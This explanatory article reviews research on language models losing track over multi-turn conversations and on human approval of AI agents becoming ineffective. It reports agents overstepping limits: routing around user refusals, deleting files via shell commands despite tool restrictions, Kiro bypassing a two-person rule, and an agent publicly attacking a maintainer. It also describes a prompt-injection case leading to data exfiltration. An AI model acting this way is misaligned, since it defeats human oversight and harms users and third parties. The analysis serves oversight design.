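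Laban and colleagues found other signs that models were building on unsuitable drafts. Final answers were 20% to 300% longer when the instruction was spread over several turns than when it was given in full at the start. Even correct Python programs were 27% longer on average, which suggests that they contained leftovers from earlier attempts. Longer replies also tended to come with lower scores on five of the six tasks. This evidence is somewhat stronger than the evidence on timing, because the researchers compared short and long replies by the same model to the same instruction. They suspect that long replies contain more assumptions, which the model later fails to distinguish from what the user said.

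Facts from the middle of a conversation also had less influence. In the summary task, each turn introduced new documents. At the eighth turn, 20% of the citations were to documents from that turn, compared with 8% each for documents from the second and third turns.

The two reasoning models in the experiment, o3 and DeepSeek-R1, lost about as much performance as the others despite reasoning more before each reply. Their replies were also 33% longer on average.

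**Recaps and fresh starts.** The simplest remedy is to repeat the facts. In the table above, a final recap recovered about half of the lost points for both models, while repeating the earlier facts at every turn recovered 18% for GPT-4o and 31% for GPT-4o-mini. A system can't add a final recap automatically unless it knows which turn will be the last, but a user who has finished explaining can write one.

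Putting the recap in a new conversation works even better. The joined-pieces setup amounts to this, and GPT-4o scored 90.9% there, compared with 76.6% when the same recap came at the end of the old conversation. In both cases the model received every fact in one message just before its final answer, so the 14-point difference reflects the harm done by leaving the old conversation in place. For GPT-4o-mini the difference was 18 points.

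Laban and colleagues advise users to ask the model to consolidate everything they have told it, then take the result to a new chat. Users should read the summary first, because the model may have mixed its own guesses with the facts. In *Lost in Conversation or Lost in Translation?*, merging the conversation into one request recovered all the lost performance for some of the document-search systems.

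Developers can train a model to wait to answer until it has the facts it needs. *Breaking Contextual Inertia* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports results for one such method, RLAAR, on a small Qwen model. Before this training, the model's score over several turns was 55% of its score with a full instruction. After training, the figure was 76%.

Training a small Llama model to ask clarifying questions, using a method called CollabLLM, did not help in these tests. Its scores fell from 22% to 21% on programming and from 44% to 43% on maths. This may underestimate the value of questions, because the simulated user was going to supply all the facts anyway, while a real user may not realise that a fact is missing until the model asks for it.

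### Errors that carry over from earlier answers

An early answer does harm mainly when the model keeps it after a new fact contradicts it. Chen, Zhang and colleagues call a model's tendency to stick to its earlier reasoning when it should not "contextual inertia". They studied small open models in conversations where the user either added facts turn by turn or gave a complete problem with wrong numbers and then corrected them.

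The researchers asked GPT-4o to rate how closely each final answer followed the reasoning in the previous reply. The ratings were usually high, and about equally high for right and wrong answers, so the models were reusing both good and bad reasoning.

GPT-4o then sorted the wrong final answers by cause. In some cases, the model repeated an error from an earlier reply. In others, an earlier reply was acceptable in itself but became misleading once new facts arrived. In the rest, the model made a new mistake in the last turn. Earlier replies accounted for 70% to 90% of the failures. The researchers included only problems that the model solved more than 70% of the time with all the facts in one message, so few of these failures came from problems that were too hard.

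That figure depends on one language model's judgement of what caused another's mistake. Li and colleagues tested the cause more directly. They took finished multi-turn conversations, replaced all the model's earlier replies with the word "Acknowledged", kept the user's messages the same, and had the model write its last answer again.

Removing the models' earlier replies raised the average score by only 2.7 percentage points, from 55.0 to 57.7. The average loss was about 19 points, and most of it should have been recovered if earlier replies caused nearly all of it. DeepSeek V3.2 pulled the average gain down considerably. It scored 14.9 points worse without its earlier replies, while the other four models gained about 7 points on average. By task, scores rose by 22 points on commands to other software and fell by 13 on programming, where earlier drafts probably contained useful work.

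The average is small because large changes in both directions partly offset each other. Among tasks with only right and wrong answers, blanking the earlier replies turned 303 of 595 failed conversations (51%) into successes and 195 of 1,329 successful ones (15%) into failures. Earlier replies may therefore have contributed to around half of the failures in this test, well below 70% to 90%. That estimate may still be too high, because some failed conversations might have succeeded if they were simply rerun.

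On a smaller set of 264 conversations, Li and colleagues repeated "Acknowledged" until each replacement was as long as the original reply. The gain was 6.8 points, almost the same as the 6.9 points with the short replacement, so the improvement didn't come merely from shortening the conversation.

They also replaced one reply at a time in 237 conversations that had gone clearly worse than the single-message version. In 64% of these, at least one replacement improved the result. But most individual replacements changed nothing, and 11% made the result worse. The harmful replies were not consistently near the end, so a rule such as "ignore the last answer" would not reliably find them. Some of the improvements were probably luck. When the researchers repeated 60 of the replacements with the largest effects, only 72% had the same kind of effect in all three runs.

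Stating the right fact may not be enough to correct a model. *Clarification Is Not Correction* (2026) describes how a model can acknowledge new evidence and still give an answer based on the interpretation it should have discarded. A reply of "you're right" is therefore poor evidence that the model has changed its reasoning. Pointing to the exact statement that is wrong may help. Earlier research cited in *Where Did We Go Wrong?* (2026) found that models struggle to correct themselves without outside feedback but can often fix an error when told where it is.

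**Training against single-turn answers.** Chen, Zhang and colleagues tried to remove the inertia by training. Their method relies on the fact that the same model often does better when it has all the facts in one message. They selected conversations where this was the case and rewarded the model for two things: a correct final answer, and an answer that the original model would have been likely to give if it had received everything at once. The reward is

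R = Rᵥ + Rₛ/G, with Rₛ = (p₁ × p₂ × … × p_L)^(1/L)

Rᵥ is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. An answer consists of L tokens, the short units of text that models produce. Each p is the probability that the original model, given all the facts in one message, would have produced a particular token of the answer after the ones before it. Rₛ is the geometric mean of these probabilities. G is the number of answers the model produces for the same conversation during training. Dividing by G keeps correctness more important than similarity.

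After training on maths problems alone, four small models improved by 10 to 14 percentage points on average across maths, programming and correction tests. Much of the gain came from ordinary reinforcement learning, which rewards the model only for correct answers. The comparison with single-message answers added about 2 to 5 points. Its bigger advantage may be that it needs no answer key, so it could be useful for tasks that software can't mark. A version without the correctness reward did about as well. The trained models still followed their earlier reasoning closely when it was good, but less so when it was bad.

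These results come from models with 3 to 7 billion parameters, far smaller than the leading commercial systems. The training also can't teach a model to solve a problem that it fails even when it has all the facts.

### New requests that break earlier work

In the snowball problem, all the facts belong to one fixed question. Real work often changes along the way, and each new request has to fit what is already there. *Regression Accumulation in Multi-Turn LLM Programming Conversations* (Ma, Huang and colleagues, 2026) examines how such requests affect working code. A regression is a change that breaks something that worked before.

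In one study, researchers gave six models 542 short Python tasks and followed each task with the same seven requests: add checks for invalid input, accept numbers written as text, store earlier results for reuse, add a new function, reorganise the code, record how often people used it, and finally make it faster. After every turn, they reran the original task's tests. Depending on the model, the code for 40% to 73% of tasks passed fewer of these tests at the end than at the beginning. GPT-4o's average pass rate fell from 90.2% to 72.4%, and that of the much smaller Llama 3.1 8B fell from 76.1% to 31.6%.

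Five of the six models had their largest loss in the second or third turn, when they added input checks or accepted new kinds of input. The type of request therefore mattered more than the length of the conversation. By the end, GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3 had broken something in nearly half of the tasks whose first version had passed every test.

Four of the researchers classified 384 failures by hand. In 55.7% of them, the new code conflicted with an earlier requirement, often because new input checks rejected input that the original task allowed. The model had apparently lost track of an earlier requirement in only 21.1%. Another 10.7% came from the growing complexity of the code or from parts the model left out, and the remaining 12.5% had already failed in the first turn.

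If most failures are conflicts, reminders should be of limited use. Consistent with this, Ma and colleagues found that restating earlier requirements before every turn did not help all the models. The only strategy that helped every model was running the old tests after each change. If the new code passed fewer tests than the previous version, the system returned to the last version that had passed them all and gave the model one more try. This raised DeepSeek-V3's final pass rate from 75.8% to 87.9%, and Llama's from 31.6% to 47.3%.

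Most users would probably see smaller gains than these, because the system checked its work with the same tests the researchers used to score it. In ordinary projects, the tests rarely cover everything that matters. The six models also date from 2024 and 2025, so the rates may be lower for current models.

Outside programming, there is often no test to run, and a series of reasonable requests can lead to an unrealistic plan. *TurnFlow* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a beginner who wants an inventory tracker in Excel. Over several turns, the user adds barcode scanning, links to a payment system, live updates across several shops, automatic orders and sales forecasts, then asks for a timeline to build it all in a couple of months. A good answer would say that this has become a large software project and that the timeline is unrealistic. The model in the example recognised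 the complexity but still supplied a monthly plan.

TurnFlow contains 490 such scenarios, with a simulated user that reacts to what the model says. Nine models passed between 42.9% and 59.6% of them. They were good at keeping track of several changing facts, with pass rates of 87% to 96%. On average, they passed only 24.6% of scenarios in which requests had grown beyond what was feasible, and 25.0% of those in which the user moved on to practical details although an earlier decision needed another look. These averages are low partly because the scoring rules required the model to question the plan. They don't measure how often such situations occur in everyday use.

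To test whether the conversation itself caused the failures, the researchers took scenarios that a model consistently failed and put all the user's facts and the final request into one prompt. Many of the failures disappeared, and the model still passed most of the scenarios it had consistently passed before. When all the constraints appeared together, models were more likely to detect that the plan was unrealistic.

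In another test, the result often depended more on the earlier conversation than on which model wrote the final answer. The test used scenarios that one model had passed and another had failed, and swapped their conversations up to the final request. Models that had failed now passed in 62.5% of cases, and models that had passed now failed in 60.4%. Results never changed when a model received its own earlier conversation.

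Three simpler remedies within the same conversation had little effect when tested on 200 scenarios: reminding the model to keep track of the user's situation, showing it a summary of the situation so far, and asking it to correct its own answer. The summaries improved one model's result by 7.3%, but none of the three raised the overall pass rate by more than 0.6%.

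## How repeated human decisions lose their effect

Extra decision points give a person more chances to notice and correct a model's mistakes, but they make a long exchange safer only if the person's answers still affect the result. A process that stops fifty times for approval can leave the person with no more influence than one that never stops. This can happen when the questions make no difference, when the person has stopped examining them, or when each step looks acceptable but the whole does harm.

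### Questions that make no difference

Chiodo and colleagues test whether a question is a real query by treating the process as a tree that branches wherever different answers would lead the program to do different things. A question passes if the tree branches there and the branches don't all have the same set of possible results. Suppose a program asks whether to add up a pile of invoices by date or by supplier. The tree branches, but the total is the same either way, so the question isn't a real query. An approval prompt that offers only "continue" and "stop" also fails the test, however often it appears, because a halt doesn't count as a result.

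Whether a question counts as a real query can depend on the other questions. Suppose a program has to guess a whole number n, and its only information is that n = m + k, where m and k are also whole numbers. It first asks whether m is even. The answer rules out no value of n, because k could be any whole number. The program then asks whether k is even. Now n must be even if the two answers were the same and odd if they were different. By the definition, only the second question is a real query, but it would have ruled out nothing without the first.

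A designer who deleted every question that changed nothing by itself would delete the one about m and make the one about k useless. A safer check is to rerun the whole process with one answer changed and the others kept the same. In this example, changing either answer turns an even n into an odd one, so the reruns show that both questions matter. (With a language model, each version needs several runs, because the result can vary even when the answers don't.)

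A question can also pass the test and still be pointless. Chiodo and colleagues give the example of a program that asks a person what 1 + 1 is. The program may depend on the answer, but it could have calculated it without human judgement.

The number of questions is also a poor measure of influence. If the route planner asked the driver three fixed yes-or-no questions, it could work out a route for each of the eight possible sets of answers, and the driver could settle all three questions by choosing from that list. Each further question doubles the list, so the planner's twenty questions give the driver about as much power as one choice from 2²⁰ options.

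Answering the questions one by one is easier, because each answer rules out half the remaining options before the driver has to read them. But the driver still can't respond to anything the planner finds along the way. And if the planner uses only three of the twenty answers, the driver has chosen among at most eight routes.

A program can also ask for an answer and then ignore it. Such a question fails the test, although the person can't tell from the screen. If a program instead does the opposite of what the person chose, its question passes, because "yes" and "no" still lead to different results. The test therefore shows whether an answer has an effect, but not whether it has the effect the person intended.

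An agent can make a user's refusal ineffective even if nobody designed it to. For *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners about how they handle permission requests. One had refused several requests from Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. Eventually the agent stopped asking and continued with a different approach, and the practitioner couldn't tell whether that approach was consistent with the refusals. Agents are designed to look for alternatives, and users often want them to, but a refusal has no effect if the alternative leads to the outcome the user was trying to prevent.

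An agent that can use a computer's command line can easily get around a block on one action by achieving the same result another way. In *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*, Zhong, Liao and colleagues (2026) studied 290 public reports of coding agents misusing files. In 77 of them, the restrictions covered the agent's built-in file tools but not the commands it could run directly. An agent that wasn't allowed to delete a file with the built-in tool could delete it with a command. Salerno and colleagues suggest letting users choose between refusing one action and ruling out a whole approach, for example between "don't open my password file" and "don't do anything that requires my password".

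### Approval without examination

A question that could change the result has no effect if the person always says yes. Zhong and colleagues counted the user's review as one of the causes in 105 of the 290 reports. In 80 reports, the agent acted with automatic approval, which some users turn on because they would otherwise get hundreds of prompts in a session. In 31, the user saw a prompt, but it contained too little information. Some reports are in both groups.

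Approval prompts can be hard to read. In one example, a user asked Codex to replace one word in a file, and the prompt displayed a chain of commands that checked whether the file existed, made the change and searched the file for both words. It also offered to stop asking about that editing command in future. Short prompts can be just as uninformative. Approving a routine-looking request to run a setup script permits whatever the script contains.

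The reports show that poor review contributes to real damage, but not how often, because nobody knows how many sessions with automatic approval went well. Most of the reports come from complaints that users posted on GitHub, a site where programmers share code, and 83 of the 290 describe a weakness without any demonstrated harm. The user was rarely the only problem. Zhong and colleagues found that the model's behaviour contributed to the problem in 168 reports and the software around the model in 218.

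Salerno and colleagues surveyed 115 practitioners, of whom 107 answered the questions about permissions. Of these, 47.7% said they read requests carefully, 33.6% said they skimmed them, and 20.6% said they approved by default. A third said they had become less careful over time. These figures probably overstate how careful people are, since few people like to admit that they don't read what they approve.

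Li, Khabra and colleagues (2026), in *Options, Not Clicks*, surveyed 16 people before a test of ConLeash, a permission system for agents. Only three said they read permission prompts carefully, and 13 said they used "Always Allow" just to make prompts go away. In the test, the same people chose "Always Allow" in only 13.3% of their decisions when they used ordinary prompts. They may have been more careful because researchers were watching, or they may use the option less often than their answers suggest.

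Even rare use of "Always Allow" can matter, because one click removes every later decision about the same tool. ConLeash replayed 50 real work sessions containing 1,435 tool uses by agents. It counted 291 that went beyond what the user had authorised, for example by deleting a folder in a different project. A standing permission for each tool would have let all 291 through without another prompt.

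An approval rate alone doesn't show how carefully people review requests. Salerno and colleagues cite a 93% approval rate for permission prompts in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. Users may have stopped reading the prompts, or 93% of the requests may deserve approval. They also describe an experiment by Yan that is more informative because the researcher knew which actions were wrong. Yan had 113 people supervise a simulated day of an agent's work, and the participants had explicitly approved most of the actions in which the agent overstepped.

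People also stop paying attention when a machine gives them very little to do. In May 2016, a Tesla driver in Florida died when his car, which was steering itself on Autopilot, hit a truck crossing the highway. US crash investigators found that Autopilot had been on for 37 minutes of the trip and the car had detected his hands on the wheel for only 25 seconds of that time. The sensor measured force on the steering wheel, so it couldn't show whether he was watching the road.

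Chiodo and colleagues describe a similar lull before an Uber test car killed a pedestrian in March 2018. The car had driven itself for 19 minutes without requiring anything of the human driver. The incidents that Wang and colleagues analysed also include cases in which people stopped supervising a system while it was still working as expected.

### Fatigue, habit, time pressure and justified trust

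People often call all of this "approval fatigue", but tiredness is only one reason for approving without looking. The others call for different remedies.

| Cause | When people look less closely | What should help |
|---|---|---|
| Fatigue | After many decisions in one session | Fewer prompts, breaks, a second reviewer who takes over |
| Habit | After many similar prompts, even when rested | Removing routine prompts, making unusual requests look different |
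| Time pressure | When a deadline is close | More time, or a rule that risky actions wait |
| Justified trust | When the machine has a good record on this kind of task | Saving human review for tasks where it has no such record |

Several of the practitioners described fatigue. One read every request and called it exhausting, and another said there were too many to go through. Habit is a separate cause of inattention. One interviewee worried about permissions at first but stopped caring after seeing many similar requests. Rest would help a tired reviewer, but it wouldn't restore attention to familiar prompts. Redesigned prompts might restore it until people get used to them too.

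Time pressure can make people skip even the first prompt of the day. One interviewee said that with three hours left to deliver something, he would read nothing, test the result and ship it. A clearer prompt won't help someone who has already decided not to read it. The remedy has to come from whoever sets the deadline, or from a rule that some actions can't go ahead without a proper check.

**Justified trust.** Checking less can also be reasonable. Suppose an agent makes one bad request in 200, and each request takes 20 seconds to read. Finding the bad one then takes over an hour of reading. That is worthwhile if the mistake would delete a customer database, but not if it would only misname a file. A more reliable agent makes each check less worthwhile, and it also raises the share of bad requests a person must catch for checking to do more good than harm.

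People misplace their trust when they extend it to situations the machine's record doesn't cover. A driver who has watched a car follow its lane for half an hour can't infer that it will brake for a truck crossing the road. Similarly, a hundred sensible edits to a program are weak evidence that an agent should have access to a live database.

The available evidence isn't enough to tell how much each cause contributes. In the practitioner survey, 31.8% said they watched an agent less closely once it had proved reliable, which suggests they had come to trust it. But 42.1% said they sometimes skipped reading the agent's reasoning "because of time, fatigue, or information overload", which combines several causes in one answer. The Tesla driver's 25 seconds could reflect habit, misplaced trust or both.

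Salerno and colleagues warn that when a permission system learns from a user's past decisions, repeated approvals may reflect tiredness or a deadline instead of a preference. A system that treats each approval as a considered choice could learn to automatically approve the kinds of requests that the user never read.

### Permitted steps that add up to a forbidden result

Even a rested, careful person who reads every prompt can approve something harmful, because the harm may not be visible in any single prompt. Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026) give an example in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*. A user asks an agent to reconcile supplier invoices and send only the summary totals to an outside auditor. An attacker has planted instructions in a note from one supplier, and they lead the agent to copy the raw invoice data into a file called report.csv. The agent then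 asks for permission to send report.csv to the auditor.

The agent's request to send the file to the auditor breaks the user's rule only because of what the agent put in the file several steps earlier. Nothing in the request itself looks wrong, since the user has allowed the agent to send files, the auditor is an approved recipient, and the file has an ordinary name. Hossain and colleagues call this a cumulative violation, because a reviewer can recognise it only by connecting the request with earlier events. A payment to a forbidden recipient is a local violation, because it is visible in the request itself.

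The problem can occur without an attacker. One interviewed practitioner gave an agent access to a whole workspace and asked it to change one project. The agent changed other projects too, and its permissions allowed each edit. Dividing the work among several agents makes the overall effect even harder to see. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (Hsu, Bankhwal and colleagues, 2026) describes a chain in which one agent retrieves data, another prepares a transaction and a third submits it, so that together they can do something none of them could do alone.

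**Keeping track of where data came from.** To detect a cumulative violation, someone or something has to remember the earlier steps. Hossain and colleagues built a monitor that records the sources of every file. If an agent creates a file z after reading files z₁ to zₖ, then

A(z) ⊇ A(z₁) ∪ A(z₂) ∪ … ∪ A(zₖ)

where A(z) is the set of sources recorded for z. The new file inherits all the sources of everything the agent read to make it, even if the agent copied nothing from some of them. This can cause false alarms, but it prevents a sensitive source from disappearing from the record when the agent renames or rewrites a file. Before the agent sends report.csv, the monitor finds the raw invoice data among its sources and compares this with the user's rule. If the record is incomplete, the monitor reports that the answer is unknown.

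The researchers then designed an approval screen, the Cumulative Consent Ledger, around this record. It shows the user's original rule, the agent's exact proposed action, and a short statement of the combined effect, in this case that the attachment comes from raw invoice data and the agent is about to send it to the auditor. The reviewer still has to decide whether that breaks the rule.

Eighty unpaid volunteers, recruited through social media, each made 12 decisions about an agent's requests, for a total of 960. Half the requests were legitimate, and the unsafe half included both local and cumulative violations. Each volunteer used one of four screens, with 20 volunteers and 240 decisions per screen.

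| What the reviewer saw | Unsafe requests approved | Legitimate requests approved | Median time per decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description of the action | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 seconds |
| The exact details of the action as well | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 seconds |
| The user's rule and a full log in time order as well | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 seconds |
| The same facts, organised around the consequence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 seconds |

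With an ordinary prompt, people approved more than half of the unsafe requests. Showing them the full log reduced unsafe approvals by 22.5 percentage points, and reorganising the same facts around the consequence reduced them by another 8.3.

That last gain may be due to chance. After adjusting for differences between volunteers and scenarios, Hossain and colleagues estimate it at 7.9 points, with a 95% interval from a reduction of 19.7 points to an increase of 3.8. The new screen also made no difference for violations that depended on a chain of earlier steps. Reviewers approved 7 of 30 such requests with the log and 7 of 30 with the new screen. The sample is small, but it suggests that one sentence about the outcome isn't enough when several steps lead to it.

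The volunteers worked under better conditions than most real reviewers. Sessions lasted about 20 minutes, and half of the requests were unsafe, so the volunteers had good reason to be suspicious. The experiment therefore measures how well fairly fresh reviewers understand a request, but not whether any of the screens would still work after months in which nearly every request is harmless.

The balance between benefit and harm would also change if unsafe requests were rare. If only one request in a hundred were unsafe, and people using the new screen behaved as they did in the experiment, they would turn down about 18 legitimate requests for every unsafe one they stopped. That might be acceptable if the unsafe request would leak confidential data, since a wrong refusal may waste only a few minutes. But it would annoy users and lead them to turn prompts off.

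In a test without human reviewers, the monitor detected 69 of 80 cumulative violations, but only 16 without its memory of how earlier steps had combined. Software doesn't get tired, yet without the history it has much the same difficulty as a person. Telling reviewers to concentrate harder on each request therefore won't solve the problem.

When the monitor could block actions by itself, one agent did something unsafe in 6 of 120 test runs, down from 52. It still completed 100 of 120 legitimate tasks, down from 104. These results come from scripted scenarios with a complete record of events. When part of the record was missing, the monitor detected 51 of the 80 cumulative violations instead of 69.

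Relying on the monitor's summary also creates a new risk that reviewers will believe it when it is wrong. Hossain and colleagues recommend linking each statement to the events behind it so that reviewers can check it, but have not yet tested whether people notice a false summary.

### How to tell whether review is real

An organisation's settings don't show whether people are really reviewing an agent's work. In their draft standard for banks and other financial firms, Hsu and colleagues propose checking what reviewers do. An agent would count as working under step-by-step human approval only if the records showed that reviewers took time over requests, sometimes edited them and sometimes rejected them. If reviewers approved by reflex, the firm would have to classify the agent as one that handles the whole task itself and asks for help when needed. The SCHUFA judgment on credit scoring draws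 a similar line between a person's formal role and their actual one. The proposal by Hsu and colleagues is a working draft and includes no test of these measures.

A very short approval time can prove that no review took place, since nobody can read a forty-line script in half a second. A long time proves much less, because the reviewer may have been doing something else or may have read the request without understanding it. In the approval experiment, people with the short description took a median of 16 seconds and still approved most of the unsafe requests. The reorganised screen led to faster decisions than the log, with no sign that they were worse, so a firm that rewarded slow approval could end up choosing the log even though it is the worse screen.

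Edit and rejection rates depend on how often the agent is wrong. If one request in a hundred is bad, a perfect reviewer rejects two out of 200, while someone who approves everything rejects none. That difference is too small to identify a careless reviewer, and a perfect reviewer would also reject none in a week when the agent made no mistakes. The rates are more useful for comparing people who review the same requests. It would be a mistake to set targets for them, because reviewers could meet the targets with pointless edits.

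**Planted errors.** The most direct way to measure a reviewer's catch rate is to insert requests that are known to be wrong and count how many the reviewer stops. The other two methods give only indirect evidence. Hsu and colleagues suggest doing this occasionally, with software that intercepts any planted request the reviewer approves so that it does no damage. The firm also has to record how many correct requests the reviewer rejects, because someone who rejected everything would catch every planted error.

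Estimating a reviewer's catch rate reliably takes many planted errors. If a reviewer catches 14 out of 20, the estimated rate is 70%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 48% to 85%. With 140 out of 200, it narrows to between 63% and 76%. A firm that can't plant that many errors for each reviewer could pool a team's results, although the team average might not show that one reviewer catches nothing.

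The planted errors also have to resemble real ones. If they are all obvious, such as a payment to a stranger, the test will overstate how well people detect a forbidden result produced by steps that are each permitted. Some should look harmless unless the reviewer knows the history. Planting many errors also makes reviewers more alert than usual, which may help if the practice is permanent but makes a one-week test misleading.

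A firm could also find out why people miss the planted errors by varying when the errors appear. A catch rate that falls during a session and recovers after a break points to fatigue. If rested reviewers miss errors in familiar prompts but catch them in unfamiliar ones, habit is the more likely cause. A drop only before deadlines suggests time pressure. If reviewers miss errors mainly in tasks the agent almost always gets right, they may be dividing their attention sensibly. The firm then has to decide whether an error in those tasks would be serious enough to justify a stricter check.

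## Unclear roles: who decides, who checks and with whose authority

Planted errors can show how carefully someone reviews an agent's work, provided that person knows the review is their job. In a long exchange, it is often unclear whose job the review is, because work can pass from one participant to another without anyone mentioning it.

Suppose a manager asks an agent to compare three venues for a company dinner. The agent sends a comparison, and she replies, "The second one looks good, can you sort out the details?" The agent emails the venue from her account and accepts its terms, including a cancellation fee. The agent then shows her the menu. She asks for a different dessert, and the agent confirms the booking.

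After her three short messages, four questions are still open:

- Who acts now? The agent began by collecting information and ended up agreeing to a contract.
- Who verifies? The manager checked the menu. Nobody compared the cancellation fee with the company's spending rules, though she may think the agent did.
- What has she delegated? "The details" could mean the menu and the seating, or the entire contract.
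- Whose authority does the action carry? The venue received an acceptance from a manager's address and will treat it as the company's word.

She could have settled most of this by adding "but don't accept anything yet", but she didn't know there would be a fee when she wrote the message. People often can't say in advance where an agent's authority should end, because the decisions that matter come up during the work.

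### Names for the user's role

*Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng et al., 2025) describes five roles a user can have, ordered from least to most autonomy for the agent.

| User's role | How the work is divided |
|---|---|
| Operator | The user directs the work, and the agent helps on command |
| Collaborator | Both plan and carry out tasks, and the user can edit the agent's work or take over at any point |
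| Consultant | The agent leads and asks the user for expertise and preferences |
| Approver | The agent involves the user only when it is stuck, when the risk is high or when an action needs approval |
| Observer | The agent does everything, and the user can read its logs and switch it off in an emergency |

An observer does trivial monitoring, since the off switch is the only control. An approver who can only choose "continue" or "stop" may be doing the same, but one who has to solve a problem for the agent is answering a real query.

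The manager started out close to an operator. After she asked the agent to sort out the details, it took the lead and consulted her about dessert. She may not have noticed the change, because every step still looked to her like giving an instruction.

Such changes matter if an organisation uses the roles to decide how closely to supervise an agent, because a classification made before the work starts can be wrong by the third message. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026) adopts the five roles for this purpose and calls for stricter controls at higher levels.

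The role names can also cause confusion. *Defining AI Agents* (2026) lists these user roles alongside another scale, in which "consultant" and "collaborator" describe the AI. An AI consultant contributes only when a person calls on it, but when the user is the consultant, the agent runs the project and calls on the user. Two colleagues who agree to use an agent "at consultant level" could therefore expect nearly opposite arrangements.

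### Several jobs for one person

These roles describe how much a person does, but not what the person is there to achieve. Crootof, Kaminski and Price (2023), in *Humans in the Loop*, list nine purposes, which can overlap:

- Corrective: finding errors and bias, and adapting general advice to a particular case
- Resilience: taking over or shutting the system down in an emergency
- Justificatory: giving reasons for a decision
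- Dignitary: making sure the system doesn't treat the people it affects as mere data
- Accountability: being answerable for the outcome
- Stand-in: serving as proof that someone has addressed the risks, with or without any real power
- Friction: slowing the process down
- Warm body: keeping a job for a human
- Interface: helping other people deal with the system

Policymakers who want a human in the loop rarely specify what role that person should play. Crootof and colleagues point out that this makes it impossible to judge whether adding the person has worked.

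Someone who has to decide, check and explain may do none of these jobs well. Suppose a clerk in a benefits office handles 60 applications in an eight-hour day, with a system that recommends approval or refusal. The clerk has eight minutes for each application, and if explaining and recording the decision takes six, two remain for finding errors.

Some of these roles would conflict even if the clerk had more time. A clerk who spends all day explaining the system's refusals gets practice in defending them, which doesn't prepare her to question them. If she must also take over when the system fails, she needs skills that fade when she only checks recommendations. And if she has to justify every override but never an acceptance, accepting is safer for her. These conflicts follow from what each job requires, but the list of roles doesn't show how much damage they do.

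### Role failures in reported incidents

Four of the failure modes Wang and colleagues found in their 695 incidents roughly match the four questions. Each percentage below is a share of either all low-autonomy incidents or all high-autonomy incidents.

| Failure mode | What is unclear | Incidents | Share of low-autonomy incidents | Share of high-autonomy incidents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unclear agent role | Who or what is acting, and in what capacity | 88 | 13.9% | 10.3% |
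| Unclear provenance | Where information came from and whether anyone checked it | 224 | 40.6% | 16.5% |
| Boundary violation | What the user has delegated in this task | 261 | 37.5% | 37.6% |
| Overextension of delegated authority | Whether an earlier permission still applies | 44 | 3.5% | 11.6% |

Boundary violations make up the same share of both groups, but overextended authority is about three times as common among the high-autonomy incidents. This is consistent with the idea that agents working across many tasks carry old permissions into new ones, though the evidence is weak because the shares cover only reported incidents.

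The individual cases are better evidence of how autonomy changes each failure. When an agent's role is unclear in a conversation, it usually misleads the user. Chatbots on Meta's AI Studio, for example, claimed to be licensed therapists and made up licence numbers. With more autonomy, an agent can appear to speak for an organisation. A support agent at Cursor, which makes a coding tool, signed its replies "Sam" and attributed a login bug to a company policy that didn't exist. Customers took the reply as an official statement, and some reportedly cancelled their subscriptions.

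In its simplest form, unclear provenance involves a single false source, as when ChatGPT invented Guardian articles and attributed them to real reporters. When AI systems act with more autonomy, people may also assume that someone has checked the work. Amazon created listings for independent retailers by copying information from their websites without their knowledge, and some prices and stock levels were wrong. The listings looked ordinary, so shoppers had no reason to suspect that the retailers had never seen them.

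People inside a company can also lose track of where information came from. After several outages of its shopping site in early 2026, Amazon said that in one case an engineer had followed inaccurate advice that an AI tool had inferred from an outdated internal wiki. Someone reading the wiki page might have noticed its age, but a tool's recommendation based on that page may not show it. Amazon attributes the outage to user error and to systems that let the error spread. The role of AI in the other outages is disputed. According to a Financial Times report described by Fortune (2026), an internal document originally listed "GenAI-assisted changes" as a factor in a pattern of incidents, but someone deleted the reference before a meeting about them.

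Boundary violations also have wider effects as AI systems become more autonomous. A student who asked an image tool for a more professional headshot got a picture that gave her lighter skin and blue eyes, but she could reject it. When the volunteer maintainer of a software project rejected a coding agent's contribution, the agent looked him up and published a post accusing him of discrimination. The agent's task was to contribute code, but its post harmed someone who had never used it.

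Overextended authority differs from a boundary violation because the original permission was genuine. Microsoft Copilot, for example, kept returning stored content from more than 20,000 code repositories after their owners had made them private. The old permission exposed data in that case, but a more autonomous agent can act on an old permission, as happened at Amazon.

### Kiro and the missing second person

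In December 2025, engineers at AWS, Amazon's cloud-computing division, let the company's coding agent, Kiro, make changes to a live system. Kiro chose to delete and rebuild the system's environment, and a service in mainland China was down for about 13 hours. According to Wang and colleagues, Kiro had inherited an engineer's elevated access and so bypassed the rule that two people must approve such changes.

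The Financial Times first reported the story, citing four people familiar with the matter. The Decoder's summary, *AWS AI coding tool decided to "delete and recreate" a customer-facing system*, reports that AWS treated its AI tools as an extension of the person operating them and gave them the same permissions. The engineers didn't need a second person's approval, which such changes normally require.

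Amazon replied that the cause was user error, "specifically misconfigured access controls", and that the same thing could have happened with any developer tool or by hand. The outage affected only Cost Explorer, which shows customers their spending, in one of 39 regions, and Amazon received no customer inquiries about it. AWS told The Stack that the engineer was using a role with "broader permissions than expected" and that Kiro asks for authorisation by default. Amazon also denied a reported second AWS outage involving AI, and a spokesperson told GeekWire that this event had happened elsewhere in the company.

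The two sides disagree mainly about whether to blame the agent or the access settings. On either account, the agent acted with permissions that came from a person's role. Amazon is right that an engineer with the same access could have deleted the environment by hand, but an engineer who types the command has decided to delete something. If an engineer asks an agent to fix a problem and lets it choose the method, the deletion may happen without anyone considering it, despite a rule meant to make two people do so. Amazon's public statement doesn't mention whether the engineer approved the deletion.

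An approval prompt wouldn't have replaced the second person. The prompt goes to the engineer whose access the agent is using, so it provides another decision by the same person. To keep the two-person rule intact, the system would need two restrictions:

- The agent's permissions are P(user) ∩ P(task), meaning only those that the user holds and the task also requires.
- The person who gives the second approval is someone other than the user whose permissions the agent carries.

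If the agent receives all of P(user), it can do the current job with every permission the engineer holds for other work. Narrower permissions might have prevented the deletion even if everyone had approved without reading.

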